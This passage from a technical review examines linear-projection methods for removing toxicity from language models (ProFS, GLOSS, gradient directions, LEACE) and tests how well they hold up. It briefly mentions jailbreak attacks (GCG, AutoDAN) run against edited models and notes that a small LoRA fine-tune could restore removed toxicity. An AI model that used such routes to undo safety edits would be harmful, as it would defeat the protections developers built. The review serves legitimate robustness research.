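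*GloSS over Toxicity* also reports that GLOSS lowered the toxicity score of OPT 6.7B from 46.5 to 35.2, whereas ProFS had almost no effect on that model. Editing the MLP value matrices can therefore work in OPT, and ProFS probably did poorly because of the directions it removed or the layers it edited. In GPT-2 medium, GLOSS with four shared directions reached a score of 20.8, which is 6 points lower than ProFS, with almost the same perplexity.

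These results need independent replication, partly because the two versions of the work report identical top tokens for different models. *GloSS over Toxicity* lists the tokens for OPT and Mistral 7B, and *Projecting Out the Malice* lists the same ones for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. Different models are very unlikely to produce identical lists, so someone probably copied the old rows and changed the model names. The lists therefore aren't reliable evidence about Llama and Gemma, though this doesn't invalidate the toxicity scores.

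### What the word list contributes

Without the word list, toxicity was 2 to 6 points higher, and GLOSS did worse than ProFS in four of the six models. So pooling directions across layers doesn't explain GLOSS's advantage by itself.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word list. An unfiltered set of candidates is more varied, so PCA probably needs more components to explain the same share of the variance, and the edit then removes more directions. That could be why perplexity in Qwen3-8B rises to 15.24 without the list. A better test would apply the word list to ProFS, dropping the directions with no offensive words while keeping a separate subspace for each layer. If this version matched GLOSS, the shared subspace would be unnecessary.

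The perplexity results include a control that removes a random subspace of the same size, at right angles to the toxic one:

| Model | Unedited | ProFS | GLOSS | GLOSS without the word list | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.85 | 14.67 | 14.03 | 14.32 | 14.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.60 | 12.47 | 11.38 | 15.24 | 13.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.67 | 10.75 | 10.14 | 10.37 | 10.32 |
| GPT-J 6B | 13.24 | 14.53 | 14.27 | 14.57 | 14.89 |
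| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.71 | 11.59 | 11.16 | 12.47 | 12.57 |
| Gemma2-9B | 15.76 | 18.76 | 17.37 | 17.65 | 17.57 |

The random subspaces left toxicity almost unchanged, but removing them raised perplexity more than removing the toxic subspace did, in every model.

This is surprising for so few directions. In Qwen3-8B, the increase means the model's probability for the correct next token typically fell by 23 percent.

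One possible explanation is that the random directions happened to overlap with something important, though that is hard to believe for six models. Another is a programming error. If the random directions weren't of length one and at right angles to each other, $I-P$ would not be a projection and could distort the output much more. Repeating the control with 20 random subspaces per model would take little compute. Until someone does this, we can't conclude from the control that the toxic directions are unusually safe to remove.

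The word list discards directions made up of stop words, letters or fragments, which is useful in layers where the toxic signal is weak. But it also biases the estimate towards profanity, and the evaluation may not reveal this bias because Detoxify also responds strongly to swear words.

Image models have a similar problem. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that if researchers estimate a concept from prompts that name it, users can get around the edit with prompts that evoke the concept without naming it. The paper instead estimates the concept from the model's internal activations. GLOSS also takes its candidates from activations, but it keeps only those that promote listed words.

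*Projecting Out the Malice* notes that another signal, such as a classifier's score, could replace the list. For example, a developer could add each candidate direction to the activations while the model continues harmless sentences, and have a classifier rate the continuations. This would take longer than checking a list, but it could detect insults and threats that contain no listed words, if the classifier recognises them.

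### Finding directions from gradients

Singh and colleagues looked for individual toxic tokens in the model's output instead of using pairs of texts. They took 2,000 prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 from RealToxicityPrompts and had the model continue each one for up to 20 tokens. They then masked each token in turn and scored the continuation again with a classifier. If masking a token lowered the score by at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, they labelled the token toxic.

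For each toxic token $y$, they calculated the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final hidden state $h$. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to $h$ would raise the log-probability fastest. They scaled every gradient to length one, stacked them as the rows of a matrix, and took the leading right singular vectors.

If $h$ is the vector that the output embedding matrix multiplies, the gradient has a simple form:

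$$\nabla_h\log p_y=(1-p_y)\,(e_y-\bar e).$$

Here $p_y$ is the toxic token's probability, $e_y$ is its output embedding, and $\bar e$ is the average embedding of all other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. After scaling, each row points from $\bar e$ towards $e_y$. The method therefore works much like a word list, except that the words come from the model's own output. It can pick up insults that a fixed list omits, but it will miss a threat whose toxicity doesn't depend on any single word.

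While the model generates text, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h-\beta Ph,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. With $\beta=1$ this is a full projection, but Singh and colleagues used lower values, which only shrink the component in the subspace. Their scores, with the released ProFS models for comparison, were:

| Model | $\beta$ | Toxicity, unedited | ProFS | Gradient method | Perplexity, unedited | ProFS | Gradient method |
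|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 50.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 7.71 | 8.94 | 9.19 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 0.6 | 39.3 | 28.7 | 25.9 | 8.96 | 10.52 | 12.18 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.3 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 36.2 | 13.35 | 16.01 | 15.31 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.1 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 53.9 | 30.01 | 33.46 | 30.16 |

The gradient method beat ProFS on both toxicity and perplexity in GPT-J. In the two Mistral models it removed more toxicity but raised perplexity more, especially in Mistral-SFT, where perplexity rose 36 percent. The comparison calls for some caution because the gradient method finds the subspace using prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, while ProFS takes its prompts from Wikipedia. The paper doesn't say whether any of the gradient method's prompts also appear in the test set.

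The subspace is also far from low-rank. Singh and colleagues kept 1,024 directions in every model, which is a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions in the larger models and every dimension in GPT-2 medium. If the gradients span GPT-2's whole space, $P$ is the identity matrix and the method just multiplies $h$ by 0.9. This shrinks every token's score by 10 percent and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Singh and colleagues attribute the failure in GPT-2 to the limited capacity of small models, but the size of the subspace is a simpler explanation. It's also consistent with the tiny changes in both scores. Testing the method with 10 or 50 directions would show whether gradients can find a small toxic subspace.

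### Editing activations instead of weights

A projection at the end of the model can reach toxic components that ProFS leaves in the residual stream. But it comes too late to change how the model processes the current token, so it only changes the scores used to pick the next token.

A fixed projection of the final hidden state doesn't have to run as a separate step. If $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output embedding matrix, then

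$$W_{\text{out}}(h-\beta Ph)=(W_{\text{out}}-\beta W_{\text{out}}P)\,h,$$

so a developer can store the edited matrix instead. In a model like GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for its input embeddings, the developer would need a separate copy for the output. Singh and colleagues ran the projection as a separate step, which added about 0.0005 seconds per token in Mistral 7B, or 3 percent.

They also argue that projecting activations should generalise better than editing the output matrix, because projections allow fewer changes. This is an argument against unrestricted edits, so it isn't a reason to prefer their method to ProFS, which also restricts its edit to a projection.

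Running the projection as a separate step is worthwhile if the system can apply it selectively, which a fixed weight edit doesn't allow. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the final hidden state whether the next token would be toxic, and applied the projection only when the classifier predicted toxicity. In Mistral 7B, this lowered toxicity to 28.6 with a perplexity of 8.58, better on both measures than applying the projection at every token.

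Perplexity on Wikipedia text was still higher than the original 7.71. A classifier that intervened only before toxic words should hardly have raised it, so this one probably had many false positives.

Another version applied weaker projections across layers 15 to 31. The toxicity score was 32.7 and the perplexity was 8.49, so this version removed slightly less toxicity than the projection at the last layer but raised perplexity less.

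### Protecting chosen directions

ProFS already protects one direction, $\mu$, through centring. A developer could protect more in the same way by projecting them all out of the difference matrix before the SVD. The extra directions might come from neutral texts about sex, gender or medicine, since words like "male" and "Females" appear alongside obscenities in some toxic directions.

But the edit then also keeps any toxicity that overlaps with the protected directions. In the earlier example, with the protected direction $(1,0,0)$ and the toxic direction $t=(0.6,0.8,0)$, the edit reduced the purely toxic vector $(3,4,0)$ only to $(3,0,0)$.

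An oblique projection avoids this. It removes $t$ without requiring the directions it keeps to be at right angles to $t$:

$$F=I-\frac{t\,n^{\top}}{n^{\top}t}.$$

We can choose any $n$ that is perpendicular to the protected direction but not to $t$. With $n=(0,1,0)$, the filter leaves $(1,0,0)$ unchanged and turns $(3,4,0)$ into zero.

The drawback of this precision is that the filter treats everything in the second entry as a sign of toxicity and subtracts a proportional amount from the first, so $(4,3,1)$ becomes $(1.75,0,1)$. If the toxic direction were $(0.96,0.28,0)$, much closer to the protected one, the filter would subtract 3.4 units from the first entry for every unit in the second, and small estimation errors would do a lot of damage. If $t$ lay entirely within the protected subspace, no such filter would exist.

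*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) develops a statistical version of this idea called SPLICE. It changes a model's vectors so that no linear classifier can predict an unwanted concept from them, but leaves their covariance with a chosen label unchanged. Of all the projections that do both, it changes the vectors least on average, by a measure that accounts for how they normally vary.

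They also proved that the extra protection makes no difference if someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularisation, because all methods that remove the same subspace then lead to the same predictions. But in an edited language model the later weights usually stay fixed, so what the projection keeps does matter. Their experiments concern gender bias and don't show how well SPLICE would work for toxicity.

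Image models provide the most direct test of protecting named concepts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, collect the embeddings of the concepts to keep as the columns of a matrix $C$ and require the weight change $\Delta W$ to satisfy

$$\Delta W\,C=0.$$

One method first projects the unwanted concept onto a subspace of safe concepts to find a harmless replacement. It then calculates the smallest weight change that makes the model treat the unwanted concept like the replacement.

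They tested it on ten kinds of object in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy on images of the erased object fell from 85.9 to 0.8 percent, while accuracy on the other nine fell by 2.4 points. With Unified Concept Editing, an older method that discourages changes to other concepts but doesn't forbid them, accuracy was 7.8 percent for the erased object and fell by 6.7 points for the others.

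The mathematics guarantees that the protected embeddings produce the same output as before, but results for the other objects still got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model adds information about word position to each embedding, so the vectors it processes differ from those in $C$. When they edited the embedding layers of a newer model, FLUX, where this problem doesn't arise, the average drop was only 0.6 points.

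The problem would be worse in the middle layers of a language model. The vector for a word there depends on all the preceding text, so protecting a single vector for "female" would achieve little. A developer would need to estimate a protected subspace from many neutral sentences, and that subspace would probably overlap with the toxic one. *Now You See It, Now You Don’t* (2025) describes a method for image and video models that calculates the overlap between what to erase and what to preserve, and explicitly protects it.

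## Does the edit remove toxicity or only toxic words?

The edit makes offensive words less likely but doesn't delete them, and an edited model may still write them when a prompt asks about them. The published tests hardly measure hostility expressed in ordinary words, so there is much less evidence about how the edit affects it. Neither Uppaal and colleagues nor *Projecting Out the Malice* reports whether a probe can still detect toxicity inside an edited model, or whether further training brings the toxicity back.

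### How edited models answer questions

Uppaal and colleagues tested two ways the edit could fail, using two prompts for each. The edit might remove only toxic words, so that the model expresses toxic opinions in polite language, or it might remove so much that the model can't discuss offensive language at all.

For the first, they gave an edited Mistral 7B two ill-intentioned requests that contain no toxic words. One asked how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network without consent. The unedited model called this unethical and possibly illegal, but then began to list the steps. The edited model answered only that you can't do it.

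Uppaal and colleagues conclude that the edited model recognises malicious intent and refuses. Its Wi-Fi answer is safer than the original, but it reads more like a false claim about what is possible than a refusal. For the second request, about a fake banking website, the original answer was already that it couldn't be done, and the edited answer added that the user would "probably succeed", so only the Wi-Fi example shows an improvement.

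These answers also come from a different edit, for which Uppaal and colleagues estimated the subspace from HH-Golden instead of the toxic pairs. This test can't show whether removing toxic directions also removes ill intent.

The second test does use the toxicity edit. When asked about the history of a common swear word, the edited Mistral 7B described it as Germanic and first recorded in 1500. When asked why a list of obscenities and slurs can be harmful, it repeated the list and explained that a racial slur may offend the person it describes. The edit evidently left the words and some knowledge about them in the model. However, Uppaal and colleagues checked the word history only against ChatGPT's answer and print no answers from the unedited model, so we can't tell whether the edit removed any knowledge.

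*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) tests a two-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 with very similar questions. Its detoxification method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, and turns down the toxic ones. The detoxified model answered much like the original, except that it censored or garbled some of the offensive words. The paper argues that detoxification should mute toxic output without erasing knowledge of toxic language. This seems sensible, since moderators can't use a model to find slurs if that knowledge is gone. By that standard, the two ProFS answers are encouraging.

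### What the toxicity score misses

Most of the other evidence concerns vocabulary. Researchers identify the toxic directions by the swear words associated with them, and Detoxify responds strongly to such words. Uppaal and colleagues measured a drop in the probability of toxic words, but we can't tell from that drop whether the remaining words are less hostile.

Implicit hostility is even harder to detect in short continuations, because a veiled threat or a contemptuous argument often takes more than 10 or 20 tokens. *Projecting Out the Malice* scores continuations of 10 tokens, and Singh and colleagues score continuations of 20. Both report following Uppaal and colleagues, whose description of the evaluation doesn't give a length.

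The sample outputs in *Projecting Out the Malice* show how much the score can depend on word choice. One prompt reads "Get your head out of your... let's be polite here". Unedited Qwen3-14B completed the insult with a crude word and scored 85.5. After the GLOSS edit, it completed the same insult with "your posterior and get to work!" and scored 1.1.

Another prompt begins "I'm sick of all the politically correct". The unedited Qwen3-8B continued with "crap" and a complaint about people who think they're better than others, which scored 95.5. The edited model's continuation dropped the vulgar word but kept the grievance, with a complaint about people who are afraid of offending anyone, and scored 9.1.

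A third prompt starts a news report about a man who "shoved his hand" somewhere. In the unedited Qwen3-14B's continuation, he gropes a woman, and the text scored 98.6. In the edited model's continuation, he takes a woman's phone, pulls her towards him and tries to kiss her, leaving her "shocked" and "scared". This text still describes an assault, but it scored 17.2.

The classifier can also mistakenly give a high toxicity score to text that insults nobody. The unedited Gemma2-9B continued the same prompt with a sermon on the sin of masturbation, which scored 91.6. The edited models mostly continued it with text about theft instead of sexual assault. That may suit a children's application, but a model that avoids the subject of sexual assault would be a poor choice for summarising court cases.

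Some samples become friendlier after the edit. For one prompt, the unedited GPT-J repeats an insult five times, while the edited model produces a call for calm and respectful discussion. This would be good evidence if it were typical, but the paper prints only three prompts, which is too few to tell. It's also hard to see why removing a few directions would make GPT-J, which had no assistant training, write like a polite assistant.

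*Projecting Out the Malice* also tested GLOSS against GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods for finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Under both attacks, the edited Qwen3 models had much lower toxicity scores than the unedited ones. But the scores again came from Detoxify, so a harmful answer in neutral language could still score low. The paper also doesn't report whether the attacks searched for new prompts after the edit, which would be a harder test.

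A better test would use prompts that invite threats or contempt, allow longer continuations, and have people rate them without knowing which model wrote them. It would also include the unedited model with offensive words banned. If raters still found the edited model's text less hostile than the text produced under the ban, the edit would have removed more than offensive words.

### Rebuilding toxic output from other vectors

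The model's remaining weights may also still produce toxic output. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, turning off the 500 value vectors most similar to a toxicity probe lowered the toxicity score by at most 8 points, so other vectors evidently contribute a lot to toxicity.

This is partly because some of these other vectors can promote toxic words when their coefficients are negative. Vector 1307 in layer 11 of GPT-2 counts as non-toxic, with top tokens such as "wik" and "follow". When the vector is reversed, its top tokens include "damn", "freaking" and "darn". *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) lists the same vector as an example.

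Such lists don't prove that the model uses these vectors to write toxic text. The researchers chose the vectors because they point away from the toxicity probe, so they point towards it when reversed. A real effect is still plausible because so many coefficients are negative. Yang and colleagues found that about 87 percent are negative in GPT-2 medium and about half in three larger models. Individual negative contributions in GPT-2 are small, but there are tens of thousands of them.

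Yang and colleagues provide causal evidence while studying what DPO does to individual neurons. In this context, a neuron is one value vector together with its coefficient. They took the original model, set the coefficients of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO training, and measured toxicity again. They scored the results with Detoxify, given here out of 100:

| Neurons changed | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral 7B |
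|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| 256 most toxic vectors | 46.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 45.5 |
| Toxic vectors with positive coefficients | 40.7 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
| The same, plus non-toxic vectors with negative coefficients | 21.6 | 46.5 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| All four groups | 13.9 | 27.8 | 26.0 | 13.8 |
| Full DPO training | 21.0 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 19.1 |

The 256 most toxic vectors account for only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. Adding non-toxic vectors with negative coefficients makes a large difference in every model except Llama. The last two of the four groups contain neurons that already wrote away from toxicity and did so more strongly after DPO. Changing all four groups sometimes works better than DPO, probably because Yang and colleagues included only neurons that DPO had shifted away from toxicity.

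The 2.5 to 24 percent measures how much of DPO's effect passes through these vectors, not how much toxicity they produce in the original model. The two can differ because DPO could leave an important toxic neuron almost unchanged. The silencing experiment tests the vectors' contribution to toxicity more directly, and its effect was also small. Together, the results are good evidence that toxicity is spread over many neurons.

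But many neurons can still write along only a few directions. Yang and colleagues defined their groups by each vector's alignment with a single probe. They changed the coefficients of 55 percent of neurons by 1 percent each, always in the direction that was less toxic according to the probe. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models. Their results are therefore evidence against deleting a few toxic vectors, but not against removing a few directions from all the vectors.

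Projecting out a subspace also avoids having to label each value vector as toxic or non-toxic. Yang and colleagues computed three toxic directions in GPT-2 medium and found that most value vectors aligned inconsistently with them. The same vector could point towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. Projection removes the vector's components along all three directions, regardless of sign.

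### How far removing a subspace solves the problem

*Projecting Out the Malice* uses the silencing result to argue for removing a whole subspace. This works as intended within an edited MLP block, because no combination of the edited value vectors can write along the removed subspace.

The block can still promote toxic words by other means, because a word's output embedding usually lies partly outside the subspace. To raise the score of token $w$ by an amount $c$, the shortest vector that the unedited block could add has length $c/\lVert e_w\rVert$. After the edit, the shortest allowed vector has length

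$$\frac{c}{\lVert (I-P)\,e_w\rVert}.$$

If the subspace contains a quarter of the embedding's squared length, the required vector is $1/\sqrt{0.75}\approx 1.15$ times as long. A slightly larger output would therefore have the same effect, provided the model can combine its remaining value vectors to produce it. The model won't necessarily do so, because its keys and coefficients suit the old value vectors. The edit disrupts the model's usual way of producing toxic words without making them impossible to produce.

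The results are consistent with this. The six larger models still score between 21 and 28 after GLOSS, although unedited parts of the models may account for some of those scores.

A single toxic subspace may not cover all layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained toxicity probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that their directions rotate substantially from layer to layer, becoming more similar only in the late layers. The paper concludes that a single shared direction isn't enough.

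This conflicts only partly with GLOSS, which removes seven directions from Llama and edits only layers 15 to 32. A probe's direction also differs from the direction in which toxicity shifts the vectors. If both groups of texts have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier uses the weights

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{toxic}}-\mu_{\text{non-toxic}}),$$

where the two means are the average vectors of the groups. Even if toxicity shifted the vectors in the same way at every layer, the probe would rotate as the other information in $\Sigma$ changed. To settle the question, one would have to compare the shifts themselves, or remove the directions from one layer at a time and measure the effect on generated text.

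### What linear erasure can guarantee

Removing a gender direction from word embeddings raised similar doubts. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited this way. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. A classifier trained on the edited embeddings of 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy.

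Gonen and Goldberg explain that the projection left most similarities between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" no longer had a component along the gender direction, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Toxicity could survive in the same way. A model might lose the direction for slurs but still associate a group of people with crime or disease.

Researchers later sought methods with stronger guarantees. *Null It Out* (2020) points out that several directions can each carry part of the same information, so one projection is usually not enough. Its method trains a linear classifier, uses projection to remove the direction that classifier relies on from the data, and trains a new classifier on the projected data. It repeats these steps until a new classifier does little better than chance.

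*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) criticises how this procedure chooses directions. The usual classifier, a support vector machine, depends mainly on the points near the boundary between the two groups. Projecting out its direction can mix those points while leaving the rest easy to separate. An effective projection must account for all the points.

LEACE, a method published in 2023, changes the vectors as little as possible, in the least-squares sense, while making the average vector the same for both groups. No linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess on any convex loss, the type used to train most linear classifiers. This is because replacing each vector with its group's average can't raise the classifier's average loss within that group, and when the two averages are equal, the replacement makes the classifier's output the same for both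 groups.

ProFS offers no such guarantee. In the worked example with three entries, removing the toxic axis leaves values of 13 or 14 on the frequent-token axis for the toxic texts and 10 for the non-toxic ones. A classifier with a threshold of 11.5 would separate them perfectly. Centring is meant to preserve this difference to protect ordinary language.

A non-linear classifier could still detect toxicity after perfect linear erasure. Suppose the toxic texts have the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the non-toxic ones have $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups average to zero, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, but the product of the two entries is positive only for the toxic texts. *Shielded Representations* (2023) therefore uses non-linear probes to decide what to remove, and its method reduces to the earlier iterative projection when the probe is linear. A transformer's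 later layers are also non-linear, so they might recover information that no linear probe could find.

### Can a probe still detect toxicity?

As with Wang and colleagues' classifier, a fair test requires new probes, trained on the edited model's vectors at each layer.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) studies a different method, which fine-tunes a model to reduce what its toxicity probes detect. It evaluates the original probes, two probes not used in the fine-tuning, and two more trained from scratch on the fine-tuned model. If the original probes no longer detect toxicity but the new ones do, the model still contains that information in another form. The same comparison would work for ProFS and GLOSS.

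A probe's results would depend on the choice of texts. A probe would almost certainly detect abuse in a text that the edited model reads, because the offensive words enter through the input embeddings. This wouldn't mean the edit had failed, since a useful model should recognise abuse. A more informative test would record the model's vectors at the end of harmless-looking prompts and train a probe to predict from them whether the unedited model would continue with abuse. If the probe did as well on the edited model as on the original, the edit would have left the signals that precede abuse intact. Those signals might still have less influence on the output, so researchers would also need to measure how the edited model continues the same prompts.

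### Would further training bring it back?

The edit should resist a method that can reverse DPO. Lee and colleagues could undo DPO by amplifying a few keys because the toxic value vectors were still in the model. Projection removes the toxic component from the value vectors, so a larger coefficient can't restore it.

Fine-tuning can restore it, because it changes the value vectors themselves. For one token, a simple gradient step changes the value matrix by $-\eta\,g\,m^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, and $m$ is the list of coefficients. The part of this change inside the removed subspace is

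$$P\,\Delta W=-\eta\,(Pg)\,m^{\top}.$$

This is zero only if $Pg$ or $m$ is zero, so training can change the weights along the removed directions whenever that improves the model's predictions. Training on abusive text would probably do this. Training on informal but harmless text might too, if the subspace also contains informal tone.

A small LoRA update can reverse the edit exactly. The discarded part of each matrix, $P_\ell W_\ell$, has rank at most $k$, so an update of rank 2 is enough for GPT-2 medium and rank 10 for the larger models. Uppaal and colleagues used rank 64 when they trained the larger models with DPO. Whether fine-tuning would find this reversal has to be tested by experiment.

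After fine-tuning an edited model for an ordinary purpose, a developer can multiply the value matrices by the stored filter again. This removes anything the training put back along those directions, but not what the model learned in its attention blocks or unedited layers. It also offers no protection against someone else who downloads the weights and wants to restore the toxicity.

One could test how well the edit lasts by fine-tuning the original model, the ProFS model and a DPO-trained model on the same data and recording toxicity throughout. One run should use ordinary conversations and another a small amount of abusive text. If the ProFS model needed many more abusive examples than the DPO model to return to the original model's toxicity score, that would support the claim that removing toxicity lasts longer than bypassing it.
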